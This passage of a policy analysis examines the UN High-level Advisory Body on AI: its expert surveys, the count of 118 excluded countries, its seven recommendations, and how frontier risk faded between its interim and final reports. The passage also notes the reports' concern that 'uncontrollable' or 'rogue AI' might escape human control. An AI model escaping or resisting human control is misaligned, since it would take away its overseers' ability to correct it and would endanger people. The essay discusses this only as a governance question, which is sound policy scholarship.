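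The submissions probably influenced the final report's treatment of data. Respondents complained that the interim report had not explained how companies' use of training data threatened people's rights and concentrated economic power, and they asked for specific functions to deal with it. The final report has a separate recommendation on data. Respondents also asked for a fuller survey of existing initiatives. In response, the members found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of seven prominent initiatives, and this became one of their main arguments for working through the UN.

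### The AI Risk Global Pulse Check

The first survey, the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, is better evidence than the summaries because the members published its results in detail. The Envoy's office ran it at the members' request from 13 to 25 May 2024, and 348 experts from 68 countries replied.

Half the respondents (175) were from countries in the Western group, including 72 Americans. Another 67 were from Africa, 63 from Asia-Pacific, 30 from Latin America and the Caribbean, and 13 from Eastern Europe. The Western group had a larger share of this sample than of the seats on the Advisory Body. The numbers of men and women were almost equal, and 127 respondents had technical expertise in training or developing AI.

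Respondents rated how concerned they were, from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned), that each of 14 kinds of harm would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread" over the next 18 months.

| Harm from AI | Concerned or very concerned (%) | Average, Western group | Average, all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity, such as disinformation | 78 | 4.28 | 4.13 |
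| Use by states in armed conflict | 75 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Inequality from concentrated control of AI | 74 | 4.06 | 4.14 |
| Malicious use by non-state actors | 72 | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Discrimination, especially against marginalised groups | 67 | 3.79 | 3.98 |
| Use by states that harms individuals | 65 | 3.80 | 3.85 |
| Human rights violations | 61 | 3.70 | 3.86 |
| Use by companies that harms customers | 61 | 3.54 | 3.83 |
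| Inaccurate information in critical fields | 58 | 3.53 | 3.88 |
| Environmental harm | 55 | 3.51 | 3.57 |
| Violation of intellectual property rights | 54 | 3.49 | 3.62 |
| Harm to workers | 52 | 3.36 | 3.54 |
| Unintended autonomous action by AI systems | 42 | 2.95 | 3.28 |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38 | 3.04 | 2.98 |

Of the respondents, 71 per cent were concerned or very concerned that harm from AI would grow. Half had become more worried in the previous three months, and almost nobody had become less worried. Women were more worried than men about all 14 harms, with the widest gap on human rights violations. Respondents who trained or developed AI were slightly less worried than the rest about most of the harms.

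The table's ranking alone does not justify giving frontier risk little space. The item closest to loss of control, unintended autonomous action, came second from last, but 42 per cent of respondents were more than "somewhat concerned" about it and another 26 per cent were "somewhat concerned". Only about a third were slightly concerned or not concerned at all.

The survey also split frontier risk between items. Unintended autonomous action covered loss of control, but no item specifically covered AI help with weapons of mass destruction. A respondent who feared that terrorists would use AI to make a pathogen would probably have expressed that fear under malicious use by non-state actors, which came fourth, at 72 per cent, but so would a respondent worried about online fraud. The results do not separate these concerns, so they cannot show how worried these experts were about frontier risk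 as a whole.

Development concerns ranked high even in a survey about harm. Inequality from concentrated control of AI came third, although that item is as much about large companies as about poor countries. The Envoy's office also asked an open question about who was most likely to suffer. Of the 188 people who gave a meaningful answer, 46 named the global South and 43 named marginalised communities.

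### Who worried about loss of control

In the Pulse Check, experts from outside the Western group were more concerned about unintended autonomous action than those inside it, averaging 3.28 against 2.95. The averages for Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean were almost identical, between 3.31 and 3.33. Eastern Europe's was lower, at 2.85, but was based on only 13 replies. These results are evidence against the common assumption that rich countries worry about losing control of AI while poorer ones worry about access to it.

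Some of this gap reflects a general tendency of experts from outside the Western group to give higher marks. They did so on 12 of the 14 items, and their marks were about 0.13 higher on average across the whole list. The gap on autonomous action was more than twice that average and the second largest of the 14. It was roughly 2.4 standard errors, and in a random sample, chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in fifty. This calculation is only a guide, because the sample was not random and 38 of the 173 people counted as non-Western lived in Western countries.

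Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, formerly the Advisory Body's research lead, argued in the Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) that a country that uses little AI faces little risk from it, so one might have expected the opposite result. Perhaps experts in such countries were thinking ahead to when they would depend on systems they had not built and could not easily inspect or switch off.

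Experts from outside the Western group were more worried about autonomous action than Western experts were, but they still ranked it thirteenth out of 14 worries. These results fit the idea that members from the global South put development first without dismissing frontier risk, but not the idea that they would have resisted a stronger passage on loss of control because it was a rich country's concern.

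### The Opportunity Scan

The second survey, the Opportunity Scan, covered only the benefits of AI. The Envoy's office ran it from 9 to 21 August 2024. The office invited over 1,000 people, and 121 experts from 38 countries replied, 58 of them from the Western group. Only the 78 who reported specific knowledge of poorer countries answered questions about those countries.

"Poorer" here means low-income and lower-middle-income countries. The richer group includes upper-middle-income countries such as Brazil and South Africa, so the survey did not compare the global North with the global South.

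Respondents expected richer countries to benefit sooner. About 70 per cent thought AI was likely to have a major positive effect on scientific discovery in richer countries within three years, compared with 28 per cent for poorer countries. The figures were about 50 and 32 per cent for economic activity, and 46 and 21 per cent for progress on the Sustainable Development Goals. Four in ten thought a major effect on the goals in poorer countries was at least ten years away.

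They also rated how much AI would contribute in particular areas over the next three years, on a scale where 1 meant no positive impact, 2 minor, 3 positive and 5 transformative.

| Area | Average, richer countries | Average, poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific discovery | 3.25 | 2.29 |
| Economic activity | 2.96 | 2.40 |
| Health | 2.75 | 2.09 |
| Education | 2.67 | 2.11 |
| Hunger | 1.89 | 1.67 |
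| Poverty | 1.80 | 1.59 |
| Reducing inequality | 1.53 | 1.47 |

These scores are low for a questionnaire that left out AI's negative effects. On average, the experts expected AI to make less than a minor contribution to reducing poverty and hunger, even in richer countries. Two in three expected it to do nothing to reduce inequality. The results support the claim that poorer countries will fall behind without help, but they give much less support to the hope that AI will soon greatly help the poorest people.

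The experts on poorer countries also rated 13 possible barriers. Weak infrastructure and lack of compute came top, at 4.46 and 4.44 out of 5, followed by problems with training and keeping skilled people. Lack of international governance and standards came last, at 3.71, though that is still close to "important". The ranking supports spending on computers and training over new forums, which was awkward for a body whose task was to recommend international governance.

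The scan came too late to change much. It closed ten days before the final report was due under the terms of reference and more than two months after the members last met in person. Drafting was well under way by then. The members had already identified skills, compute and data as the main needs in their interim report. They could use the scan to illustrate those choices and perhaps adjust the wording, but it is unlikely to have been why they made them.

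### Invitations and time limits

For both surveys, the organisers started with the contacts of the Envoy's office and the members, including people who had attended deep dives. For the Pulse Check, they then added experts suggested by early respondents and approached regional networks to find more people from under-represented places. For the Opportunity Scan, they also used the contacts of two UN bodies, the International Telecommunication Union and the trade and development agency UNCTAD.

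This is a reasonable way to reach experts in 68 countries in under two weeks, but the percentages describe the people who replied, not AI experts in general. People tend to suggest colleagues who share their interests, so a pool that started with sessions on health, schools and farming would have included fewer specialists in loss of control than one that started with sessions on advanced models. About 12 per cent of those invited to the Opportunity Scan replied, and they may have been the ones with the most to report about AI's benefits. The final report does not give the number of invitations for the Pulse Check, so its response rate cannot be calculated.

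The members called the Pulse Check sample "strong" and "balanced", and the UN library's record for the advisory body's final report describes the exercise as the most comprehensive global scan of AI risks to date. The sample was balanced by sex and between the Western group and everyone else, but balancing it by opinion would have required knowing beforehand what experts thought.

The 18-month limit probably did more to lower the score for loss of control. An expert who took the question literally and expected AI agents to escape human control in 2028 should have answered "not concerned". A low score could therefore mean that a respondent thought loss of control was impossible, or just more than 18 months away. The wording also favoured harms that were already growing, such as disinformation, over those that might arrive suddenly.

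The surveys covered a longer period for benefits than for risks. In the Opportunity Scan, experts looked three years ahead, and one question let them place major benefits more than ten years in the future. The members therefore had survey evidence on what AI might do for development in the 2030s, but none on what might go wrong after November 2025. That is a serious imbalance for a report that had to weigh benefits against risks. The staff may simply have wanted answers that governments could act on quickly, but this left out the period that worries people most about frontier risk.

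Another UN survey from the same year, the *Global Risks Perception Survey* (United Nations, 2024), covered global risks of all kinds over a longer period. More than 1,100 people in 136 countries took part, according to IISD, a think tank on sustainable development. IISD's headline lists AI and frontier technology among the top risks for 2025 to 2031. The two surveys' questions were too different for a direct comparison, but the result suggests that concern about AI was not limited to the short term.

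The period the Pulse Check covered is now over. In July 2026 Maria Ressa, a co-chair of the UN's new Scientific Panel, said that risks to societies, security and the human species were already "too high", UN News (2026) reported. The Pulse Check has not been repeated, so it cannot show whether the experts surveyed in 2024 have come to agree with her. The advisory body's members had proposed that the panel run a similar survey every year, and Fournier-Tombs later argued that the panel's assessments should be repeatable so that governments could compare risks from one year to the next.

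## The seven recommendations and the place of development

The members presented their seven recommendations as remedies for three gaps in how countries governed AI in 2024. The representation gap was that most countries had no part in the main international initiatives. The coordination gap was that those initiatives, and the UN's own agencies, had no reliable way to work together. The implementation gap was that governments and companies made commitments but often lacked the money, skills or follow-up to carry them out.

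### The 118 countries

The evidence for the representation gap is a count. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI took seven initiatives from outside the UN and checked which of the 193 Member States had joined each one:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the group that drafted an AI treaty for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states (2022–2024)
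- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit (2023)
- the ministers' statement from the next summit, in Seoul (2024)

The G7 countries had joined all seven. Another 68 countries had joined at least one, and 118 had joined none.

| Regional group | Member States | In none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
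| Latin America and Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Western group | 29 | 0 | 0% |

The total depends heavily on which initiatives the members counted. They left out all UN initiatives, including two General Assembly resolutions from 2024 and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which all of UNESCO's member states adopted. Adding any one of these would have reduced the 118 to about zero. It was reasonable to look at initiatives outside the UN separately, but the count then shows that the 118 countries took part in governing AI mainly through the UN, not that they took no part. That finding suited the advisory body, which was itself part of the UN.

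The members also left out regional agreements, though not consistently. They counted the Council of Europe's treaty as interregional, presumably because countries such as Japan, Mexico and Peru helped to draft it. All 46 of the Council's members also took part, so almost every state in Europe had at least one entry. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy did not count, because everyone involved came from one region. If it had, all 48 African countries on the list would have been removed, leaving 70 countries.

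The G7's work on AI raises a similar problem. The advisory body's members counted the G7 ministers' statement, which covers only seven countries, but not the Hiroshima Friends Group, a wider group of governments that support the G7's principles for AI developers. According to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025), the group has 54 states, including Laos, Vietnam, Kenya and Nigeria. The members also did not count a Chinese initiative from October 2023. About 40 states, mainly from the global South, took part in its workshops, but China never published the full list, so the members could hardly have counted them.

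The seven initiatives were a small sample. Global Partners Digital (2023), which mapped the field as the Advisory Body started work, found more than 50 active international initiatives, nearly a quarter of them from the UN system.

In *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly*, a Brookings Institution commentary on a leaked draft of the final report, Kerry (2024) objected that the count overlooked countries that took part in other ways. He named 19 from the global South that had participated in the OECD's work, the Global Partnership, the Friends Group or the Bletchley summit. But most of the 19, such as Brazil, India and Kenya, were already among the 75 countries the members had counted as taking part. His list therefore weakens the figure less than the treatment of the African Union does.

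The qualifications soon disappeared. In the press release for the final report, *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), the 118 countries are "missing entirely". A 2025 release from the UN's trade and development agency, republished by eTrade for all, describes them as absent from AI governance without explaining the sample. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) still cites the figure, alongside a newer index in which only six of 40 countries had signed all five of the main declarations on AI safety. That index supports the claim that few countries join everything, but it doesn't show how many of the other 153 countries join nothing.

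### Why absence might matter

Kerry thought it made sense for the G7 to lead, because AI was most advanced there and small groups of like-minded countries can move faster than a group of 193. The members accepted that selectivity was "understandable at an early stage" but argued that wider representation would matter more as the rules matured, for both equity and effectiveness.

Effectiveness is the better argument, according to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), because gaps in a regime give bad actors somewhere to move or hide, as with terrorism and cybersecurity. It is also the argument that bears on severe risks. The members noted that a ban on some kinds of AI would be enforceable only if every country accepted it. For some years, though, an agreement among the few countries where companies train the largest models might address most of the frontier risk. It is harder to see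 how a small group could settle equity, since the people with the complaint would not be part of the negotiations.

The members used the representation gap mainly to argue for development. In a footnote, they listed subjects that mattered to the excluded regions but were neglected by the big initiatives: training data, access to compute, skills, discrimination and the use of AI in war. They cited the Pulse Check as evidence that priorities differed, but Western and other experts had differed more over unintended autonomous action than over discrimination or war. The members could have argued that the excluded regions were more worried about losing control of AI, but they left that subject off the list.

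### Coordination and implementation

The UN's documents illustrate the coordination gap. The members listed 27 UN instruments that might apply to AI, such as the Convention on the Rights of the Child, and 23 of these are binding. Another 29 documents from the UN and related organisations are specifically about AI, but none is binding. The binding rules are therefore old ones that somebody has to interpret for AI. Coordination between countries was still "limited and uneven" in January 2026, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026).

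The members' account of the implementation gap is mostly about money. They found no global fund with the size and mandate to build AI capacity in poorer countries. The UN's Joint SDG Fund, which supports the Sustainable Development Goals, had a stream for digital projects, but that stream had paid for only one, worth $250,000. They also cited an analysis of grants made by mostly American foundations between 2018 and 2023. In that analysis, only 10 per cent of the grants for AI projects related to the goals went to organisations based in low- or middle-income countries.

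### Science, dialogue and standards

The first three recommendations would help countries to agree on facts, compare policies and use the same terms. None comes with a budget.

The scientific panel would have 30 to 50 experts, serving as volunteers for an initial period of three to five years. States could nominate candidates and candidates could nominate themselves, as with the Advisory Body. The panel would publish an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, a quarterly digest on uses of AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, and extra reports when new risks or gaps in governance appeared. This schedule slightly favours development, since the digests would appear regularly and the extra reports only when needed.

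The panel would mainly summarise other people's research. The members hoped it would narrow the knowledge gap between companies with expensive laboratories and everyone else. But they did not propose giving it a right to demand information, so it would have to rely on what companies published or agreed to share.

The policy dialogue would take place twice a year alongside existing UN meetings. One meeting could focus on opportunities and the other on risks, the most even split between the two in any of the recommendations. Governments would lead one part of each meeting, and companies and civil society would contribute to another. The members left open whether all states would attend every session or take turns in smaller, regionally balanced groups. Participants would discuss the panel's reports and compare national policies, but they would have no power to make rules. States could also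 voluntarily report serious AI incidents that had overwhelmed their agencies.

The standards exchange is a response to the rapid growth in AI standards. The main international standards bodies had published three by 2018 and 117 by June 2024, but they had not agreed on definitions of words such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency". A company could meet one body's standard for a transparent system and fail another's. The exchange would bring these bodies together with companies, civil society and members of the scientific panel. They would keep a register of definitions and standards, debate their quality and identify where new ones were needed. The UN would not write any standards itself. Kerry still thought the proposal went too far, because the exchange would evaluate the standards bodies' work as well as collect it.

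### Skills, money and data

The next three recommendations are about access to AI, and the members grouped them under the heading "common benefits".

The capacity development network would link training centres affiliated with the UN, ideally one or two in each region. The centres would train officials to govern AI and would lend trainers, compute and data to researchers and social entrepreneurs working on local problems. They would also offer online courses, fellowships and "sandboxes", controlled settings where developers can test a system before releasing it. Much of the computing power would come from shared time on existing machines. The members compared this to a "distributed-CERN", after the European physics laboratory whose member countries share equipment that few of them could afford alone.

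The global fund would pay for much of this. It would support compute, data sets, testing tools and a library of AI models. Governments, companies and philanthropists could give money or in-kind contributions such as computing time. An independent board with members from government, business, philanthropy, civil society and UN agencies would oversee the fund. Contributions would be voluntary, and the members did not propose a charge on AI companies.

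The members estimated that $350 million to $1 billion a year would be needed, including in-kind donations, and noted that this was less than 1 per cent of private investment in AI in 2023. Guterres later suggested a larger sum (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026).

The fund's stated aim is modest: to "put a floor under the AI divide". The members did not intend to guarantee computing resources that "even the wealthiest countries and companies struggle to acquire", and said that more compute might not always be the answer. The fund would help a country use and adapt AI, but not compete with OpenAI or Google.

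The data framework would begin with a UN agency such as the Commission on International Trade Law, which drafts model laws for cross-border business. Governments and other participants would agree on definitions and principles for training data, and on common standards for recording where data came from and how developers may use it. They would also encourage marketplaces for anonymised data and data trusts, in which trustees control access to a group's data on terms the group sets. The framework could produce model contracts instead of binding law. It would create no new rights over data and would leave national privacy laws as they are.

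### The AI office

A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would coordinate the other six proposals. It would report to the Secretary-General, borrow some staff from other UN agencies, and use existing resources where possible. Its formal tasks would be to support the other bodies, talk to companies and civil society, and advise the Secretary-General.

The members listed in more detail what the office could do in its first year. It would recruit the scientific panel, help to create the standards exchange and design the fund, which should pay for its first projects within six months of being set up. It would also support the policy dialogue, where "an initial priority topic" would be risk thresholds and safety frameworks in different countries. A risk threshold is a level of danger at which a developer or government has to act, for instance when a model can give real help to someone making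 a biological weapon. This topic is the clearest reference to frontier risk in the plans for the new bodies, but it appears in a box of possible activities, not in the recommendation itself.

Neither the office nor any of the other proposed bodies would have the power to inspect, license or punish anyone. The fund would come closest to having leverage, because it could attach conditions to its money. The members said they had considered what could realistically happen within a year, and that Member States had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation.

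### A crop-disease model

Suppose a university team in a country without enough compute wants to build a model to recognise crop diseases from photographs of leaves. The team has two programmers, an agronomist and a few thousand photographs from nearby farms.

Under recommendation 4, the team could apply to the nearest centre in the network for time on its processors. Trainers there could show the programmers how to adapt an existing image model, which takes far less computing power than training one from scratch. The team could test the result in a sandbox, and one of the programmers might win a fellowship at a university or technology company.

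Recommendation 5 would create a fund to pay for these services. The fund could cover the shared processors and a library where the team might find a suitable model to start from. It could also pay experts to put together a high-quality set of labelled leaf photographs, which companies have little commercial reason to produce. The members named agriculture as a field where data was scarce and dedicated efforts were needed. They also suggested "reasonable usage fees" to help cover running costs, so access would not necessarily be free.

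Recommendation 6 would help the team get more data. A farmers' cooperative could put its photographs in a data trust and allow their use for research on plant disease but not for selling pesticides. The team could use a model agreement to obtain photographs from an institute in a neighbouring country, so neither side would need to pay lawyers to write a contract from scratch.

The team would still have no right to any of this. The centre could be full, the fund could choose other projects, and a seed company with a million labelled photographs could refuse to share them. The recommendations also would not pay for the electricity and internet connections that the team needs to work and farmers need to use the finished model. Experts in the Opportunity Scan rated weak infrastructure as the biggest barrier for poorer countries. The members supported calls for investment in basic infrastructure,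 but none of the seven recommendations covers it.

The limit on advanced compute would do little harm to this team, because a leaf-recognition model is small, but it would matter much more to a team that wanted to train a large language model in its own language. The members knew of a company in the global South that had spent $70 million on a single three-month training run. Five such runs would use up the fund's entire annual budget at the lower estimate of $350 million. The members therefore had good reason to concentrate on small and medium-sized models, such as ones for teaching farmers in their local language.

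### Counting the tasks

The seven recommendations contain 24 lettered tasks, which allow a rough measure of the balance between development and risk. The table sorts each task by its own wording, whichever recommendation it belongs to. A task counts as benefit-sharing if it is about spreading access to AI, skills, data or useful applications. It counts as risk if it is about harm, incidents, safety or accountability, and as both if it covers the two together or could serve either equally well.

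| Recommendation | Benefit-sharing | Risk | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Digests on the Sustainable Development Goals | Reports on new risks and governance gaps | Annual report |
| Policy dialogue | None | Voluntary sharing of incidents | Best practices; common understanding of governance measures; discussion of the panel's reports |
| Standards exchange | None | None | Register; debate on standards; search for gaps |
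| Capacity development network | Links between existing efforts; trainers, compute and data | None | Training officials in governance |
| Global fund | Compute; data sets and research; library of models and data | Testing tools; governance and safety solutions | None |
| Data framework | Data trusts, marketplaces and model agreements | Standards for the origin and use of data | Definitions and principles |
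| AI office | None | None | Support for the other six; outreach; advice to the Secretary-General |
| Total | 7 | 5 | 12 |

Half the tasks serve both purposes, and benefit-sharing has a small lead among the rest. Some of these classifications are debatable, but either of two possible changes would widen that lead. The fund's two safety tasks would also give poorer developers useful tools, and moving them to "both" would reduce the risk total to three. The data framework's definitions are partly meant to promote cultural and linguistic diversity, so they could count as benefit-sharing, which would raise that total to eight.

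The difference is larger for frontier risk, since all seven benefit-sharing tasks deal directly with development concerns, while none of the five risk tasks mentions loss of control or weapons of mass destruction. The panel's extra reports and the sharing of incidents could cover these dangers, but they could just as easily cover fraud or faulty medical software. The data standards mainly concern people's rights.

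Two of the five risk tasks fall under the fund, which is a development tool. The fund would pay for benchmarks and tests to encourage "safe and trustworthy" models, and for governance and safety solutions that could be used anywhere. The members also wanted the training centres to build risk assessment and safety testing into their work. The crop-disease team could then check whether the model fails on a local variety of maize without having to design the tests itself.

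Combining shared compute with safety testing is efficient, and it gives governments that mainly want compute a reason to support safety work. But the tests would mostly be used by people on the shared machines, whose models would be small. The companies that train the most capable systems have their own computers and would not need to apply to the fund. Unless those companies or their regulators chose to adopt the same tools, most of the safety testing the recommendations would fund would cover the developers least likely to cause a frontier risk.

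### What could explain the balance

The priority given to development could equally reflect the wishes of officials and members from the global South or limits set by the mandate, the secretariat and Member States. Guterres had asked for much the same emphasis in 2020. Kerry also noted that both General Assembly resolutions on AI in 2024, one led by the United States and the other by China, made development the priority. By July the members therefore knew what governments on both sides of that rivalry would support. Given the terms of reference, one would also expect the lack of new powers, the reliance on existing agencies and the small office.

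The fund is the proposal most likely to have come from the members. In April 2023 Guterres had passed on a suggestion for a fund, but it was for research on existential risks. The members instead proposed one for compute, data and testing, and estimated its cost. This is a clear move towards development, but it is not strong evidence of the members' influence, because the idea could have come from the staff and poorer countries often ask for money at the UN.

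If the explanation based on safety-minded members is right, their influence should be stronger in the discussion than in the numbered recommendations. Consistent with this, the 24 tasks don't include frontier risk, but the office's possible first-year activities mention risk thresholds. The explanation based on company members predicts the light duties on companies, but the duties on governments are equally light.

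Counting tasks cannot show which of these explanations is right. A count gives a fund worth up to $1 billion a year no more weight than a register of definitions, while a comparison by money alone would put development far ahead. The totals also depend on how the drafters divided the work, since they could have written the fund's five tasks as two. Most importantly, people with different motives could have agreed on the same list. An executive who wanted new customers, a minister who wanted processors and a safety researcher who wanted testing tools would all have had reason to vote for the fund.

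## Extreme risks and the decision not to propose an agency

The 24 tasks in the final report don't include frontier risk. The members discussed it elsewhere in the report, mostly in footnotes, boxes and the last pages before the conclusion. They had addressed it much more directly in the interim report nine months earlier.

### Frontier risk in the two reports

In its interim report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI put "larger safety issues" in a separate category. These included autonomous weapons, live surveillance by police, and a concern that "uncontrollable or uncontainable AI" might threaten humanity's existence. The members added that people disagreed about whether and how to assess such a threat. They also wrote that AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and that they could not rule out "rogue AI escaping control". They wanted the world to be able to monitor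 such dangers, report them and respond quickly.

They also used the precautionary principle, borrowed from environmental policy, to answer any objection that the risks were too uncertain to act on. Under this principle, a lack of scientific certainty is not a reason to do nothing. For example, a government can restrict a chemical while scientists are still arguing about how harmful it is.

None of these statements is in the main text of the final report, and the precautionary principle remains only in a footnote about environmental law. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI did mention extinction in the main text, but as something other people feared, and contrasted those fears with the hopes of people who expected almost unlimited benefits from AI. Its footnote citing the May 2023 statement on extinction did not mention that four of the body's members had signed it.

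The members then wrote that they did not know which future was more likely and would focus on near-term opportunities and risks, "based on science and grounded in fact". They were less strict about benefits, writing in a box on scientific research that some claims about AI might be hype but that its long-term potential "appears promising".

A few other references to frontier risk remain in the final report. In a footnote, the members suggested that the policy dialogue could debate a ban on developing uncontrollable systems. They proposed workshops on whether the most advanced models should be open source. They also wrote in the main text that nobody understood AI's inner workings well enough to fully control its outputs. The report therefore includes many of the concerns of people worried about frontier risk, but they are hard to find.

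The same 39 people put their names to both reports, so the membership alone cannot explain why the language became weaker between December 2023 and September 2024. Possible causes include the consultations, which had no session on loss of control; the views of Member States, which were negotiating the Global Digital Compact at the time; and a drafting decision by the members or staff. There is no public record of the discussion that would show which of these contributed.

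### Sorting risks by who is vulnerable

In the interim report, the members looked at risk in terms of the technical flaws of AI systems, how people misuse or rely on them, and who is vulnerable to harm. In the final report, they organised the subject around vulnerability alone. They argued that compiling a complete list of AI risks for all time would be "a fool's errand", because the technology and its uses keep changing. They thought it more useful to ask who was at risk, where, and who should be accountable.

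If a facial recognition system makes mistakes, someone who sorts risks by vulnerability would start with the people whom police might wrongly arrest, rather than with the system's error rate, as someone who sorts by hazard would. They would also ask who should be held responsible. Sorting by vulnerability is a sensible way to think about harms that fall more heavily on some people than others, and the members used it to discuss the needs of children.

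Their list, in Box 4 of the final report, has 21 entries under four headings.

| Who or what is vulnerable | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 4 | Dignity, health and safety, life opportunities |
| Politics and society | 9 | Discrimination, democracy, national security, cultural diversity |
| Economy | 7 | Concentrated power, technological dependency, underuse of AI |
| Environment | 1 | Excessive use of energy, water and minerals |

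Neither loss of control nor extinction has an entry. The closest phrase to loss of control is "loss of human autonomy", but that seems to be about a person's freedom to make choices. It is one of several examples under individual dignity, next to surveillance and AI-assisted targeting. Weapons of mass destruction are mentioned more directly, as "interaction with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear systems", but this is the last example in an entry on individuals' health and safety, after loneliness, autonomous cars and access to health care. A pandemic that terrorists started with AI's help would presumably belong there or under international security.

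The members can hardly have overlooked loss of control. The Envoy's office based the Pulse Check's 14 harms on this way of categorising risks, and one of them was unintended autonomous action, with "loss of human control" as an example. The members had the Pulse Check's results months before they published Box 4, but did not add an entry for loss of control.

Sorting risks by vulnerability made extinction easier to leave out. If an AI system escaped human control, everyone might be in danger, so a government would learn little from asking who was vulnerable. It would need to know how the system could escape and how likely that was. But the framing did not force the members to omit extinction. They could have listed humanity as a whole, or future generations. Their conclusion did mention future generations, as people who should not inherit the risks.

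It suited development concerns much better. The box includes technological dependency, unequal economic opportunity and underuse of AI, so the members' discussion of risk also covers development, and a country's lack of access to AI counts as a risk just as misuse does.

### Seven functions, from soft to hard

The members did not propose a particular institution in the interim report. They listed seven functions that international governance of AI should carry out and arranged them by "institutional hardness". They did not define this term, but the order suggests that they meant how much authority over governments and companies each function would need. The last column below gives the closest match among the final report's recommendations.

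| Function in the interim report, softest first | Closest match in the final report |
|---|---|
| 1. Scan for future developments and build scientific consensus | Scientific panel |
| 2. Make national rules compatible and align them with international norms | Policy dialogue |
| 3. Bring together standards and frameworks for safety and risk | Standards exchange |
| 4. Help people develop and use AI across borders, including through liability rules | Data framework, but nothing on liability |
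| 5. Share data, compute and talent for the Sustainable Development Goals | Capacity development network and global fund |
| 6. Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses | Voluntary sharing of incidents in the policy dialogue |
| 7. Develop norms and ensure compliance and accountability | None |

The recommendations cover most of the first five functions, a small part of the sixth and none of the seventh. The members had written in the interim report that new coordination and supervision were "required" and should be the job of "a new organizational structure". They eventually recommended a small new AI office that would have no supervisory role.

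The UN's press release for the interim report, *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), had raised expectations further by presenting the functions as tasks for "a potential institution" and including binding norms on accountability among them. The members had been more careful about global enforcement, writing only that they could not rule out a need for it.

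The interim report also estimated how long each part of the system would take to set up. It gave six to twelve months for regular scientific assessments to start, two to three years for negotiating norms or treaties, and more than three years for enforcement, for monitoring and verification, and for an emergency response capacity with "off-switches". By that estimate, even if governments had started work the day the report came out, none of the last three would have been ready before the end of 2026. A recommendation in September 2024 to begin negotiations would have fit that timetable without committing anyone to opening an agency soon.

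### What Guterres had said about a nuclear model

Guterres had publicly favoured an agency before he appointed the members. On 12 June 2023 he told reporters that he would be "favorable" to one inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. According to China Daily's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023), he also said in those remarks that he intended to create the Advisory Body to "seriously prepare" what the UN might do. VOA described him more cautiously as open to the idea of an agency.

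Five weeks later, Guterres spoke at the UN Security Council's first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he welcomed calls from "some Member States" for a new UN entity. In the published text, he named three possible models: the IAEA; the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets safety standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research. The entity would help countries benefit from AI and reduce its risks, and would run internationally agreed "mechanisms of monitoring and governance".

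These remarks weaken the theory that the members simply wrote what Guterres wanted. They mostly did so on development, but they did not propose an agency, an idea he had publicly supported. Their scientific panel does resemble one of his three models, the climate panel. That model is the weakest of the three because it can inform governments but cannot inspect anything or set standards.

### The argument against an agency for now

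The members gave their reasons in several different parts of the final report. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. An agency could not monitor or enforce anything until states had accepted obligations in a treaty.
2. Nobody had yet made the case for giving an agency such powers over AI.
3. Member States had little appetite for an expensive new organisation.
4. AI is too different from nuclear power or aviation for the UN to copy an existing agency.
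5. Lighter bodies could start work within about a year and would warn the world if the danger grew.
6. The UN should therefore set up the lighter bodies now, and Member States should reconsider an agency if the risks become more serious.

The claim that an agency needs a treaty first is largely right for inspections, because a country has no duty to admit inspectors unless it has agreed to. But if the treaty would take years, that is a reason to start negotiating early. The claim also does not apply to every kind of agency, since the members described financial bodies that secure compliance without a treaty.

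The members attributed the second claim, that others had not made the case for an agency, to their consultations. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because none of the expert sessions was about the safety of advanced models, where one would expect to hear the case. Some respondents had asked for an entity with real powers. The members could also have made or rejected the case themselves, since their mandate allowed them to recommend an agency's functions, form and timelines. They listed possible functions but gave no timetable and no definite form. By reporting that others had not made the case, they avoided saying whether they thought there was one.

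The members probably decided against proposing an agency mainly because Member States had little appetite for one. They published no evidence of this, such as how many governments they had asked, but it is easy to believe. An agency that its biggest members refused to fund or admit would have achieved little. Still, this is a political judgement and does not reduce the danger. The members also recommended a costly global fund, so expense alone did not always deter them.

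This part of the argument fits the explanation that the mandate and Member States set the report's limits. The report discusses a possible agency over 16 paragraphs and a two-page box but does not propose one, which also fits the prediction that safety-minded members would influence the discussion more than the recommendations. The evidence that companies blocked an agency is weaker. The six functions that the members listed for a possible agency include safety standards, monitoring, investigation of incidents, verification, emergency responses and peaceful uses of AI. They do not include restricting deployment or tracking compute, which OpenAI had suggested for such a body, according to a Reuters report in MalaysiaNow, *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023).

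### Lessons from nuclear, aviation and finance bodies

The members discuss the claim that AI is too different from other technologies, setting out both the comparisons and their doubts about them.

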